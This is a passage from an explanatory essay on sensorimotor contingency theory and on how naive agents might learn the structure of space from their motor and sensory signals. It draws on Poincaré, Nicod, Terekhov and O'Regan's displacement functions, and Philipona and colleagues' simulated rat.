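# Sensorimotor contingency theory and learning the structure of space from sensorimotor prediction

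## What is a sensorimotor contingency, and what does the theory claim?

The central claim of sensorimotor contingency theory is that perceiving consists in mastering the rules by which one's own movements change one's sensations. These rules are called sensorimotor contingencies. One is that when a person's head turns left, everything in view slides to the right. Most later work starts from the version of the theory in O'Regan and Noë's *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). O'Regan, an experimental psychologist, and Noë, a philosopher, wanted to explain visual experience. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since used the theory to ask whether an agent with no built-in geometry, which has only its motor commands and sensor readings, could discover from the regularities between them that it inhabits a space, how many dimensions that space has, and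 where things are in it.

In 2001, O'Regan and Noë looked to what the perceiver does to explain why seeing feels different from hearing. The common assumption at the time was that the brain builds an internal picture of the scene, and that activity in this picture produces seeing. They thought this left the main question unanswered, which was why activity in one patch of cortex should feel like seeing and activity in another like hearing. Since Johannes Müller's work of 1838, physiologists had answered by pointing to the nerve pathways that carry the signals, but nothing about a pathway or its impulses explains why it should yield sight rather than sound.

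### Engineers with scrambled controls

O'Regan and Noë ask the reader to imagine engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they did. By pressing levers and watching how the readings change, the engineers can gradually work out which levers drive the vessel, which move its robot arms, and which lights show signals from sensors on the hull.

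On this view, the brain is in the same position as the engineers. Nothing marks an incoming impulse as visual or an outgoing impulse as one for the eye muscles. Vision differs from the other senses in "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes" that movements produce.

The engineers, however, already know that there is a vessel, that it floats in three-dimensional water, and what a camera is, so their task is to match wires to concepts they have. The question about space is harder because it concerns a naive agent, which has raw motor and sensory signals but no knowledge of its body, its sensors or space.

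O'Regan and Noë sort contingencies by their source. Some come from the sensory apparatus. When an eye rotates, the image shifts and distorts across the curved retina. The image flows outward when the body moves forward, and it vanishes during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears, and stepping towards the source changes the loudness but not the pitch. According to O'Regan and Noë, seeing and hearing are different senses because their contingencies differ in these ways.

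Other contingencies depend on the properties of objects. A coin projects an ellipse when it tilts, and a face takes up less of the view as it recedes. Sighted adults barely notice such changes, but people who gain sight late do. In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described a boy of 13 or 14 who, after treatment for blindness, could not understand how his father's large face fitted into a locket. O'Regan and Noë identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. That set is infinite, so the brain must extract laws from it. These object contingencies bear most directly on space, since touch gives access to many of the same properties by different rules. For example, we can close a hand around an object, and we don't feel it from a point of view.

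### The straight line

The best argument that such laws could reveal geometry uses the example of a straight line. When the eye moves from the middle of a long horizontal line to a point above it, the line's image shifts from one arc on the retina to a smaller one, and the corresponding activity in the cortex changes from a thick patch to a thin, banana-shaped strip. If seeing required a faithful inner picture, the brain would need a mechanism to undo this distortion.

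If the eye instead moves along the line, the stimulation does not change, provided that the line is very long and looks the same throughout. The line's image still falls on the same receptors.

Write **m** for the motor state, the settings that fix where the eye points, and **s** for the sensory state, the list of receptor readings. In given surroundings the one determines the other: **s** = φ(**m**). The function φ is the sensorimotor law for those surroundings. If the eye moves along the line from **m**₁ to **m**₂, then φ(**m**₁) = φ(**m**₂). Suppose next that someone scrambles the optic nerve, so that the brain receives c(**s**) in place of **s**, where c is some fixed reshuffling. Equal inputs to c give equal outputs, and therefore

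c(φ(**m**₁)) = c(φ(**m**₂)).

The regularity holds for any c. If c loses no information, the converse also holds, and a movement that changed the stimulation before the scrambling still changes it afterwards. O'Regan and Noë add that a corrugated retina or very poor optics would make no difference. Such distortions move with the eye, so they become part of c. An agent that can only tell whether two stimulations are the same can therefore discover a fact about the line without knowing its own neural code, provided the code stays fixed while it explores.

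This result is stronger for codes than for lines, because unchanged stimulation alone doesn't identify a line. A blank wall also leaves the stimulation unchanged under every small eye movement, and an eye that could rotate about its line of sight could follow a circle of uniform width without any change in its input. The line differs in which movements leave the stimulation unchanged. To use that difference, an agent needs some understanding of how its movements relate to one another.

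### Knowing how, and the idea's ancestors

Mastery of these laws is practical. Few people could describe how the image of a curved surface deforms as they walk round it, yet they notice at once when new glasses change the usual pattern. O'Regan and Noë compare the perceiver to a missile's guidance system, which tracks an airplane because it is "tuned to" how each turn shifts the target's image. They add that the perceiver must be exercising the mastery now, and a person can exercise their know-how about bottles only when there is a bottle to explore.

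Exploring doesn't require constant movement. O'Regan and Degenaar stress potential action more than actual action. This idea goes back to Donald MacKay, whose work in the 1960s and 1970s was the main inspiration for the 2001 theory. MacKay considered someone who holds a bottle without looking at it. If the hand stays still, the signals from the skin fade, yet the person still feels a whole bottle. MacKay proposed that this happens because the nervous system is ready for what would follow if the hand slid up to the narrow neck or down to the rough paper label.

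The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) traces the idea that perception depends on action back to George Berkeley, who argued in 1709 that sight by itself conveys no distance. In his account, people learn from experience to associate what they see with what they would touch after walking a certain distance. Berkeley took the two-dimensional layout of the visual field for granted, but in the nineteenth century Hermann Lotze and Hermann von Helmholtz tried to derive that from movement too.

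Lotze and Helmholtz asked how the mind assigns a direction to each spot on the retina. Lotze proposed that each spot has a "local sign". When light strikes a point P, the eye tends to turn so that the light falls on the fovea, the small central area of sharpest vision. The turn produces a series of muscular feelings, p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, which is unique to P and serves as its label. The eye doesn't need to turn each time, because the stimulus evokes p₀ and memory supplies the rest. Helmholtz kept the local signs but based them on the commands sent to the muscles instead of the feelings that come back. As evidence, he cited the fact that when people with paralysed eyes try to look to one side, the whole scene seems to jump that way, although no muscle has moved. Robotics researchers face the same choice, since they can define the motor state as either a commanded posture or a reading of the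 posture that the body has reached.

### Four meanings of one term

O'Regan and Noë never formally defined sensorimotor contingencies, and their examples differ. Their straight-line example concerns what *would* happen under any eye movement, while others depend on what a perceiver actually does in response to what it has just sensed. In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) distinguished four notions of sensorimotor contingency and illustrated them with a person squeezing a sponge between finger and thumb.

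| Notion | What it covers | The sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | How the sensory state depends on the motor state for a given body and surroundings, whatever the agent chooses to do | Pressure rises as the grip closes, and disappears when the fingers open wider than the sponge |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths an agent really follows once its sensations also steer its movements | The person squeezes up to a certain resistance, lets go, and squeezes again |
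| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern within those paths that serves a task | The distance the fingers travel before meeting that resistance separates soft sponges from hard ones |
| Sensorimotor strategy | An organisation of such patterns that the agent prefers by some standard | A worker who sorts thousands of sponges weighs speed against accuracy |

The sensorimotor environment is the same function φ, which Buhrmann and colleagues write as **s** = g(**m**), with **m** free to take any value. In the habitat, **m** is no longer free, because the agent's internal state drives it and sensation alters that state. The distinction clarifies an awkward passage in the 2001 paper, which says that a broken missile still has "ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. The missile may follow stable paths, but they do not count as coordination because they do not serve the task.

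To show that the notions are distinct, Buhrmann and colleagues simulated an agent on a one-dimensional track with a single distance sensor. They used artificial evolution to tune its small neural network until it approached narrow bumps and avoided wide ones. A complete chart of how the sensor would respond at every position and speed was not enough to explain this behaviour. They also needed the network's internal dynamics, which had two settled states, one for each direction of travel. At a narrow bump, the agent was repeatedly drawn from one state towards the other and so hovered near the peak, whereas at a wide bump it settled into one state and moved away.

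Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, reduces the scheme to two main terms. A *constraint* is an immediate physical consequence of a movement, such as the flow of the image when the head turns. A *habit* is a pattern that unfolds over time, such as an outfielder catching a fly ball by running so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in view. In the simplest mathematical version, the sensory state is a vector, and each action is a matrix that multiplies this vector to give the next state. The multiplication is the constraint, and a sequence of multiplications is the habit. Pak concedes that this version is linear, whereas real senses are not, and that it assumes the world changes only through the agent's actions.

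Most of the mathematics of space concerns constraints, that is, the function φ. In many simulations the experimenters draw the agent's motor states at random, so the agent does not choose its movements.

### A claim about consciousness and a claim about space

O'Regan and Noë mainly wanted to explain consciousness. They argued that experiences are things people do, that "qualia" (the supposed inner feels of red or of pain) are an illusion, and that science therefore has no gap to bridge between brain and feeling. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, O'Regan later distinguished the quality of an experience from being conscious of it. Contingencies constitute the quality. The softness of a sponge, for example, is the fact that it yields when pressed. Being conscious of that quality also requires a form of cognitive access that lets a person use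 the fact in planning, reasoning or speech. Someone who chats while washing up can handle the sponge without consciously feeling its softness. Missile guidance systems and thermostats also exercise sensorimotor laws, and O'Regan holds that they surely feel nothing. So even according to the theory, learning the contingencies of space would not be enough to make a robot conscious.

The claim about space is more modest and easier to test. O'Regan and Noë write that sensations in themselves "are situated nowhere", and that a perceived location is an abstraction which accounts for regularities in how sensations change. Their example is an experiment by Charles Lenay, who attached one light-sensitive cell to the forefinger of blind or blindfolded people. The cell gave a beep or a vibration whenever it pointed straight at a lamp. Users soon stopped noticing the beeps and reported an object out in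 front of them, even during moments of silence. They could judge its distance by moving the arm in an arc while keeping the cell on the lamp. For an upper arm of length 1, with angle α at the shoulder and β at the elbow, the lamp's distance is

L = sin α − cos α · tan(α + β).

Each distance thus corresponds to its own curve of arm postures, and the person stays on the lamp by keeping to that curve. The experimenters know the formula, but the person has only muscle signals, which are complicated functions of the two angles. An agent with only these signals might notice that its postures fall into families, but it would still have to discover that the families form an ordered series and that the order is nearness. Around 1900, Henri Poincaré proposed how an agent might take steps like these, and the mathematical work on space builds on his proposal.

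### What there is to learn, and why prediction became the test

We can define "discovering space" using four mathematical ideas. For example, a robot arm with three joints might move a camera over a table, on a mount that keeps the camera facing the same way. The motor state has three numbers and the sensory state may have thousands, but two numbers are enough to specify the camera's position.

- **Dimension** is the number of independent ways in which something can vary. The space of camera positions has dimension two, which matches the length of neither list.
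- **Topology** concerns which positions are neighbours. It survives any stretching that does not tear or glue, so a grid on a rubber sheet keeps its topology however hard someone pulls.
- A **metric** adds distances: whether the step from A to B is as long as the step from C to D. The London Underground map shows which stations are adjacent and distorts how far apart they are.
- A **transformation group** is a collection of changes in which any two, carried out in turn, make another member, every change has one that undoes it, and doing nothing counts as a change. The rigid displacements of an object on the table form such a group. Two slides give the same result in either order, whereas a slide and a turn generally do not, and facts like these describe the table's geometry without mentioning positions.

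The remaining ideas come from machine learning. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step to reduce error. An **encoder** is the part of the network that turns an input, such as an image or a motor state, into an internal list of numbers called the latent representation. In **self-supervised learning**, the correct answers come from the data, so nobody has to label it. For example, a network can be trained to predict the next sensory state from the current one and a movement, with the state that actually follows serving as the correct answer.

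"Mastery" of a sensorimotor contingency is hard to measure, but an agent that has grasped how its movements change its sensory input should be able to predict those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the ability to predict the effects of one's own movements as the common requirement of sensorimotor contingency theories. Prediction also addresses a gap in O'Regan and Noë's theory, which explained little about how anyone acquires this know-how. A machine can learn from its prediction errors, which it can compute from its own signals without access to the space outside. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* tries to fill the same gap with Jean Piaget's account of child development.

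In *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020) prove that under certain conditions a naive agent can predict how its displacements will change its sensory state, and that these predictions combine in the same way as the displacements. If one movement followed by another always has the same predicted effect as a third, the agent can treat the third as their combination, even though it has never observed a position. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) go further and conjecture that a network trained only to predict will learn to encode its motor states in a way that reflects space, because doing so helps it predict cases it has not encountered.

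Good predictions alone do not show that an agent has learned the structure of space. With enough memory, it could look up what followed each movement in familiar surroundings without any grasp of space. Researchers therefore also compare the agent's latent representation with the true positions, which they know and the agent does not. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train a network to predict its own next latent representation. The network could do this perfectly by encoding every image alike, so they also require that the action be recoverable from the representations before and after it. This is what they mean by respecting sensorimotor contingencies.

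Researchers also disagree about whether mastery is a matter of prediction at all. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, distinguishes mastery that lies wholly in an agent's internal machinery from mastery that also includes its interactions with the world, and objects to an account that locates mastery in the brain's predictive models. The bump-sorting agent illustrates the objection. It reliably told wide bumps from narrow ones, but Buhrmann and colleagues found nothing in its network that represented the contingencies it was using.

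## What could space be to an agent that has only motor and sensory signals?

An agent that knows only its motor and sensory signals can notice that moving undoes some changes in its sensations and not others. Poincaré derived the idea of space from this difference, in an argument he first published in 1895 and repeated in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). The space of geometry is infinite, has three dimensions, and is alike at every point and in every direction. By contrast, the image on the retina is flat and has an edge, and an object makes a stronger impression at the centre of the image than near the edge. Each muscle adds a sensation that can vary by itself, so a "space" of muscular sensations would have as many dimensions as the body has muscles. Poincaré concluded that the idea of space must come from the laws by which sensations follow one another, because no single sensation could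 provide it.

### Changes that movement can undo

If an object moves in front of us, we can follow it with our eyes and bring its image back to the same spot on the retina. If it changes colour, no eye movement brings the old sensation back. Poincaré called the changes that we can cancel by moving changes of position, and the rest changes of state. He later compared a half-blue, half-red ball that turns from its blue side to its red side with a round vase of blue liquid that a chemical reaction turns red. The eye receives the same impressions in the same order from both, but walking round to the other side brings the blue back only with the ball.

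To use this test, an agent must know which changes it made itself. Poincaré thought people know this because their own movements are voluntary and come with muscular sensations. A being that never moved could not discover space, since it would have no reason to treat an object moving away differently from an object changing colour. A being whose movements were involuntary, or that felt nothing when it moved, could not discover space either.

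Cancelling also lets an agent recognise the same displacement in objects that have nothing in common. Suppose a red box slides from one end of a table to the other, and later a green bottle makes the same trip. The two changes of sensation need not share anything, but the same movement of the body cancels both, and this alone makes them the same displacement. Poincaré's *L'espace et ses trois dimensions* (1903) gives a rule that keeps such sorting consistent: if a movement *u* of the agent cancels two changes in the surroundings, *a* and *b*, then any other movement *v* that cancels *a* also cancels *b*. We know from experience that this holds, though it isn't logically necessary.

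The displacements form a transformation group, which has six dimensions according to the 1903 article. Three concern where the body is and three concern which way it faces, so the group is related to space but not identical to it. To get from six dimensions to three, an agent has to ignore the differences between movements that leave, say, a fingertip at the same point.

### A world in which everything shrinks

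An agent can cancel a displacement only if the object keeps its shape as it moves and the agent's sense organs keep their arrangement. Poincaré therefore held that a world without solid bodies would have no geometry. He then imagined a world whose solids behave differently from ours. It lies inside a sphere of radius *R*, and its temperature at a distance *r* from the centre is proportional to *R*² − *r*², so it falls to absolute zero at the surface. Everything in it, including the inhabitants' bodies, grows or shrinks in proportion to the local temperature. Light bends in a way that matches the shrinking.

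Set *R* to 1, and let an inhabitant lay measuring rods end to end from the centre outwards. The number of rods needed to reach the distance *r* is proportional to

∫₀ʳ d*t* / (1 − *t*²) = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

Reaching 0.99 takes nearly five times as many rods as reaching 0.5, and no number of rods reaches the surface, so this world is infinite to its inhabitants.

The inhabitants could still cancel changes by moving. An object shrinks as it moves outwards, but someone who follows it shrinks by the same rule, so their sensations of touch and sight return to what they were. The inhabitants would therefore separate changes of position from changes of state just as we do. Their displacements would also form a group, but a different one from ours, so their geometry would not be Euclidean. An agent therefore learns by compensation how things move relative to its own body, whatever that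 body is doing meanwhile.

Poincaré took this to mean that experience cannot show which geometry is true, only which is the most convenient. He also thought that the mind already has the general concept of a group, at least potentially, and that experience guides the choice of one group among many. A naive agent would need either that concept or some procedure that serves the same purpose.

### Nicod and the lion in the landscape

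The philosopher Jean Nicod asked what it would take for geometry to be true of sensations. According to *Interpretation, Logic and Philosophy* (Gandon, 2023), he treated a set of geometrical axioms like an equation whose unknowns are words such as "point" and "congruent". Anything that makes the axioms true when put in place of these words is a solution. Triples of numbers are one solution of Euclid's axioms. In his 1924 thesis, Nicod looked for others among sensations and the relations that a perceiver notices between them. For example, someone who watches an eagle glide past and flap its wings once perceives the flap as falling within the flight. Nicod thought that a perceiver can group sensations so that the groups obey geometrical laws, even though such relations are not geometrical in themselves.

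He compared this to a puzzle picture in which a child looks for a lion hidden in a landscape. The lion is made of the same lines as the hill and the tree. A complete description of the lines need not mention the lion, but someone who finds it has learned something about the drawing. There may also be more than one way to find a lion, just as one set of sensations may contain several spaces.

Nicod used this to object to Poincaré, who had concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether Euclid's geometry is the true one. As Gandon explains, Nicod replied that the question has a definite answer once someone says which physical relation "congruent" stands for. In the shrinking world, if two lengths are congruent when the same rod fits both, the geometry is non-Euclidean, and the inhabitants are right to say so.

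### Pairing postures by matching sensations

Neither author left a procedure that a machine could run. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016) provide one in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* and explain it with about the simplest agent possible. Its body is a tray on a line. Inside the tray, a muscle slides a single light sensor from one end to the other, and a second sensor measures the muscle. The second sensor's reading is the motor state. This reading changes unevenly as the light sensor moves, and the agent has no information about how the reading relates to the movement.

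The agent can slide the sensor from end to end and tabulate how much light it receives at each motor reading. This table is its sensorimotor law for the current scene, and while the scene stays still, the agent can use it to predict everything it will sense. Then the scene slides sideways and the predictions fail. If the scene has not slid too far, the sensor can still reach some of the same parts of it from different places in the tray, where it receives the same light as before. The agent pairs each old reading with the new reading at which the sensation matches. Terekhov and O'Regan call this pairing φ. It takes one motor state to another, whereas a sensorimotor law takes a motor state to a sensory state.

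Suppose the motor readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to sensor positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the scene shifts by 3. The table gives the brightness the agent would record in two unrelated scenes.

| Motor reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the sensor (unknown to the agent) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Scene A, before the shift | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Scene A, after the shift | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
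| Scene B, before the shift | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Scene B, after the shift | 1 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

In scene A, the brightness 7 moves from reading 0 to reading 2, and the brightness 2 moves from reading 1 to reading 3. The values in scene B are different, but they move between the same readings. So φ sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, whatever the scene contains. The old readings 2 and 3 have no corresponding new readings, because what the sensor saw there is now at positions 6 and 7, beyond the end of the tray.

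The general reason takes three lines. Write *x*(*m*) for the position of the sensor at the motor reading *m*, and *f*(*x*) for the brightness of the scene at position *x*. Before the shift, the agent senses *f*(*x*(*m*)). After the scene has moved by *d*, the sensor at any position receives what used to be a distance *d* further back, so at the reading *m*′ the agent senses *f*(*x*(*m*′) − *d*). The sensations match when *x*(*m*′) = *x*(*m*) + *d*, and therefore

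φ(*m*) = *x*⁻¹(*x*(*m*) + *d*).

φ depends only on the agent's body and the size of the displacement, not on the scene *f*, so the agent needs just one φ for each displacement, whatever the scene. This is Poincaré's point about the box and the bottle, in a form that an agent can compute from its own signals. Terekhov and O'Regan borrow Nicod's word and call the φ functions "sensible" rigid displacements, meaning displacements within the agent's own sensory world.

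The φ functions also combine as displacements do. In the example, a shift of 1 sends reading 0 to 1 and reading 2 to 3, and a shift of 2 sends reading 1 to 2. Applying the first and then the second takes reading 0 to 1 and then to 2, and the φ for a shift of 3 likewise sends 0 to 2. That φ also sends 1 to 3, but the two steps can't, because after the first shift the matching piece of the scene is at position 2, where the sensor never stops. Terekhov and O'Regan point out that each φ covers only the readings at which the old and new scans overlap, so a chain of them may cover fewer readings than the single φ for the whole displacement. The φ functions therefore do not strictly form a group, although the displacements do.

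### What the derivation takes for granted

The scene must be varied enough for each place to look different. In front of a blank wall, every reading matches every other and φ is undefined. An agent with one sensor will also find accidental matches, since two lamps may be equally bright. Adding sensors makes such matches rarer.

A worse problem is that a single sensor can't distinguish a slide from a stretch. Suppose the scene deforms so that whatever was at *x* is now at *h*(*x*). The sensor finds a match wherever *x*(*m*′) = *h*(*x*(*m*)), and *f* drops out as before. So φ being the same for every scene isn't enough to show that a displacement is rigid. Two sensors a fixed distance apart can distinguish the two cases, because after a stretch no position of the pair restores both sensations at once, except by accident. Poincaré set the same requirement when he said that only movements that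 carry the sense organs as a block can cancel a displacement. The designers of a simulated agent meet this requirement by building a rigid retina, which is the source of the agent's notion of rigidity.

### The simulations

In *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, Terekhov and O'Regan (2019) describe a one-dimensional simulation, first presented in 2014, of an agent with two light sensors 0.1 apart on a track of length 1. The agent found the φ functions for 191 displacements, with gaps near the two points where the motor reading barely changes as the sensors move. Steps that belong to the same φ have the same length, even when the motor reading changes by different amounts, so they could rescale the readings to follow true position closely.

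The 2016 agent lives in two dimensions. It has a square retina that slides inside a square tray without turning. Eight proprioceptors, which sense the body's own posture, are scattered over the tray, and each one's output depends on its distance from the retina. Terekhov and O'Regan spaced them unevenly so that the motor readings would give a distorted picture of the retina's position. Nine photoreceptors sit at random places on the retina and differ in how sharply they respond to a nearby light. The surroundings consist of 200 lights scattered over a square three times as wide as the retina's range of movement.

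The agent scanned by moving its retina over a grid of 201 by 201 positions and storing the motor and sensory readings at each. The experimenters then made it jump to a new place, where it scanned again and looked for matches. It counted two sensory states as equal if the readings of all nine photoreceptors differed by less than 0.005. The jumps covered a grid of 91 by 91 destinations, and the agent obtained one φ for each, 8,281 in all.

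In these runs the lights always moved rigidly with respect to the agent, so it never had to distinguish rigid displacements from deformations. In pilot runs, Terekhov and O'Regan also let the surroundings deform along one axis. The φ functions from these deformations had less than 3% as many matched pairs as those from rigid displacements, and they depended heavily on the particular lights. The agent could therefore discard them by keeping only functions with enough matched pairs.

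In the displacement test, one of three that followed, the agent saw a ring of 40 lights move and worked out the function φ for that change. It then saw a ring, square, triangle or star make a similar move from a different starting position, and compared the two φ functions to judge whether the displacement was the same. It could do this even though the shapes gave it quite different sensations.

In the test of an "unchanging medium", the agent had to distinguish its own jumps from changes in its surroundings. While the agent jumped, the ring stretched or shrank by up to 50% along one axis. The agent looked for the φ that best predicted its new sensations from its old ones, and if even that φ left a large error, it judged that the ring had changed shape. Comparing the sensations directly would have misled it, because shifts and deformations can look alike.

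For relative position, the agent made one jump to a reference point and stored the φ for that jump. Then, among new lights, it made two, three or four jumps and composed their φ functions. If the result was close enough to the stored φ, it judged that it had reached the same place by another route. Relative position is more abstract than displacement because it treats many different routes as equivalent.

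These tests show that the φ functions contain enough information for the three judgements, but they are weaker evidence that an agent would come to make those judgements. Terekhov and O'Regan set the agent's threshold for "same displacement" so that it accepted 90% of displacements within 0.005 of each other, which required knowing the true distances. They used the same threshold in the test of relative position. They also wrote the rules for scanning, matching and composing. In the earlier paper, they called their algorithm ad hoc and said that they had not yet described how an agent could find the functions autonomously. They suggested that the guiding principle might be economy, since one set of φ functions that works for every scene is a far shorter description than a separate record of each scene.

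### An agent that lives in sound

The derivation of φ does not require *x* to be a position. Terekhov and O'Regan illustrate this with an agent, inspired by Nicod, that cannot move and senses only sound. It consists of one hair cell, like those in the inner ear, which vibrates most strongly at its resonant frequency. The agent can stiffen or relax the point where the hair is attached, which changes the resonant frequency, and it senses the stiffness and the strength of the vibration. Its surroundings are a continuous note or chord.

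The agent scans by running the hair through its range of stiffness and recording how strongly it vibrates at each setting. When the note changes, the curve of vibration strength against stiffness shifts, and the agent can pair each old setting with the new one that produces an equally strong vibration. If a note rises from 200 to 300 hertz, for example, the setting tuned to 200 hertz pairs with the one tuned to 300, and 220 pairs with 330. The same pairing φ works if a chord of 200 and 250 hertz rises to 300 and 375. A displacement here multiplies frequencies by a number instead of adding a distance, but two displacements in a row still make a third, and each can be undone by another.

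So the agent ends up with a "space" of pitch. Transposing a chord counts as moving an object without changing its shape, the musical scale is the unchanging medium, and the relative position of two chords is the interval between them. To this agent, a piece of music would be rather like a silent film in which objects appear, move and vanish.

Terekhov and O'Regan call this notion of space "incorrect" because it doesn't correspond to physical space. They conclude from such considerations that the three-dimensional space we perceive could be nothing but a construct that simplifies our limited sensations and actions, and that there may be no physical space.

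The example of the sound-only agent doesn't support that much. The agent's world contains a real quantity, frequency, which varies along a line. Chords shift along that line as wholes, and the agent can retune itself to match. When Terekhov and O'Regan drop the assumption of physical space in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, their formal conditions still require a variable *x* on which the sensations depend, motor readings that fix *x*, and an agent that can change it. There must also be changes in the surroundings that transform *x* in the same way whatever the surroundings contain, and these transformations must form a group. A world that meets these conditions already has the structure that the agent discovers. By Nicod's standard, the line of frequencies is a one-dimensional space, and the agent is right about it unless it takes pitches to be places.

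The example does show that an agent can't tell from its φ functions what the variable is. An agent that slides a sensor past lamps and one that retunes a hair cell could arrive at the same functions, and neither could work out from its signals which kind of world it lived in. This limits what the agent can know, but it gives no reason to doubt that something outside the agent has the structure. If anything, the fact that one φ keeps working in scene after scene is a reason to believe that something does. A line is also an easy structure to find outside physical space. In three dimensions an agent can turn, which trades width for depth, and it's hard to think of a set of non-spatial qualities that trade off in this way. No movement turns pitch into loudness, for example.

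### Bodies that cannot make the right movements

The changes an agent counts as spatial depend on which ones it can cancel by moving. The retina in the two-dimensional simulation slides but doesn't rotate, so Terekhov and O'Regan say that their agent would count an object's relative position as a spatial property but not its orientation. If a square turned 45 degrees, the agent would have to treat this like a change of shape or colour. Conversely, an agent that could stretch its retina, in surroundings that often stretched, would count stretching as a displacement. Terekhov and O'Regan add that physical space might have further dimensions that people take for non-spatial properties because no human movement can compensate for changes in them.

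The agent cannot learn displacements in a direction if, in its surroundings, moving that way has no effect on its sensations or an ambiguous one. In the simulations, the scene stays still during each complete scan, and everything in it then moves together. When one person walks across a crowded room, most of the view stays where it was, so no single φ accounts for the whole change.

The method also fails for an agent that walks. The derivation of φ requires each motor reading to correspond to one position of the sensor, which is true for a sensor that slides within the body. But after a full stride, a walking agent's joints are back at their starting angles while its body is a step further on, so the same motor reading corresponds to many positions. Terekhov and O'Regan acknowledge that their algorithm would have to change to handle such an agent.

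## Can an agent count the dimensions of space without knowing its body?

An agent can count the independent displacements that its world allows by comparing the sensory changes it causes while the world is still with those the world causes while the agent is still. The changes found in both sets are compensable. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, demonstrated this method on a simulated organism with arbitrary input and output connections. They suggest that notions like body, space and object could arise because brains try to use a small number of parameters to account for how their inputs depend on their outputs.

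To count the dimensions of space, an agent only has to find out how many independent displacements there are. The method Terekhov and O'Regan later proposed requires more, because the agent has to work out what each displacement does to its motor readings.

### Two sets of changes and their overlap

The environment now changes too, so the sensorimotor law becomes **s** = φ(**m**, **e**), where **e** is the state of the environment. The agent controls **m** and observes **s**, but it has no access to **e**.

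Suppose the agent starts from a reference state and varies its motor signals slightly in every way it can, while nothing around it moves. Its sensory state then changes only in certain directions. Because the changes are small, these directions form a flat space, called a tangent space. The agent then returns to its starting posture and stays there while its surroundings vary. The resulting sensory changes form a second tangent space.

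The dimension of the overlap follows from a rule of linear algebra:

dim(overlap) = dim(body) + dim(world) − dim(both).

Here "body" and "world" stand for the two tangent spaces, and "both" for the space of all changes that occur when the body and the world vary together. For example, the floor of a room and one of its walls have two dimensions each. Together they span three, so they share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, the line where they meet.

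An eye that slides along a line in front of a lamp is about the simplest case. If the eye is at *m* and the lamp at *e*, the readings of the photoreceptors depend only on the difference *e* − *m*, so **s** = *g*(*e* − *m*). When the lamp moves a little to the right, the readings change exactly as they would if the eye moved the same distance to the left. Moving the eye, the lamp, or both can therefore change the readings in only one direction, and the overlap is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If there is a second lamp that moves independently, the lamps can change the readings in two directions. Moving the eye as well adds no new direction, so the overlap is still 1 + 2 − 2 = 1.

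The agent must first discard its proprioceptive signals, which carry no information about the surroundings. According to the Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for an independent reimplementation of the 2003 method, the agent identifies these signals by holding its motor command fixed while the surroundings change and finding which signals stay constant.

### Why the sensors' code drops out

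The mathematics is fullest in a second paper, which the three wrote with Olivier Coenen for the NeurIPS conference of 2003. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, consider joint changes of the body and the surroundings that leave the sensory state as it was. An example is the eye and the lamp both moving one centimetre to the right. If *f* is such an invisible change, then

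φ(*f*(**m**, **e**)) = φ(**m**, **e**).

The change remains undetectable if other sensors deliver the same information in a different code, for the same reason as in O'Regan and Noë's straight-line example, where only the eye moved.

Philipona and colleagues also prove the converse: if two sensorimotor laws have the same invisible changes, one law is a recoding of the other. The invisible changes therefore capture everything about a sensorimotor law that doesn't depend on the code. They illustrate this with a light sensor of unknown make in a world with a single lamp. The reading one metre from the lamp depends on the sensor, but any sensor of this kind gives equal readings at all points one metre away. The invisible changes are the rotations about the lamp, which depend on physics rather than on the sensor.

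An agent can't observe these invisible changes directly, since they involve **e**, but it can find them through the overlap. If moving the eye and the lamp together has no effect, then the effect of moving the lamp alone is the exact opposite of the effect of moving the eye alone. Both effects therefore lie in both tangent spaces. The agent can look for small motor commands whose effects lie in the overlap, which Philipona and colleagues call "measuring rods".

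This works under two conditions. While the agent keeps still, different small changes in the surroundings must produce different sensor readings. The match between body and world must also hold in other surroundings, because two unrelated changes might happen to have the same effect in one scene.

### The virtual rat

To test the idea, Philipona and colleagues simulated the head of a rat. Each eye had a lens, a pupil, eyelids and 40 light-sensitive cells scattered at random over a flat retina. Each ear measured loudness and was most sensitive to sources straight ahead. Four whiskers on each side of the jaw stuck to anything they touched and signalled how far they were bent. In total, the head had 80 + 2 + 8 = 90 sensors. A random matrix mixed their outputs into 300 sensory signals, so every signal the algorithm received combined sight, hearing and touch.

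The algorithm also issued 300 motor signals, which another random matrix reduced to 16 settings of the head. Six of these controlled the head's position and orientation. Each eye had five more, three for its direction and two for the openings of its pupil and eyelids. The surroundings consisted of nine lights that could each move in three dimensions.

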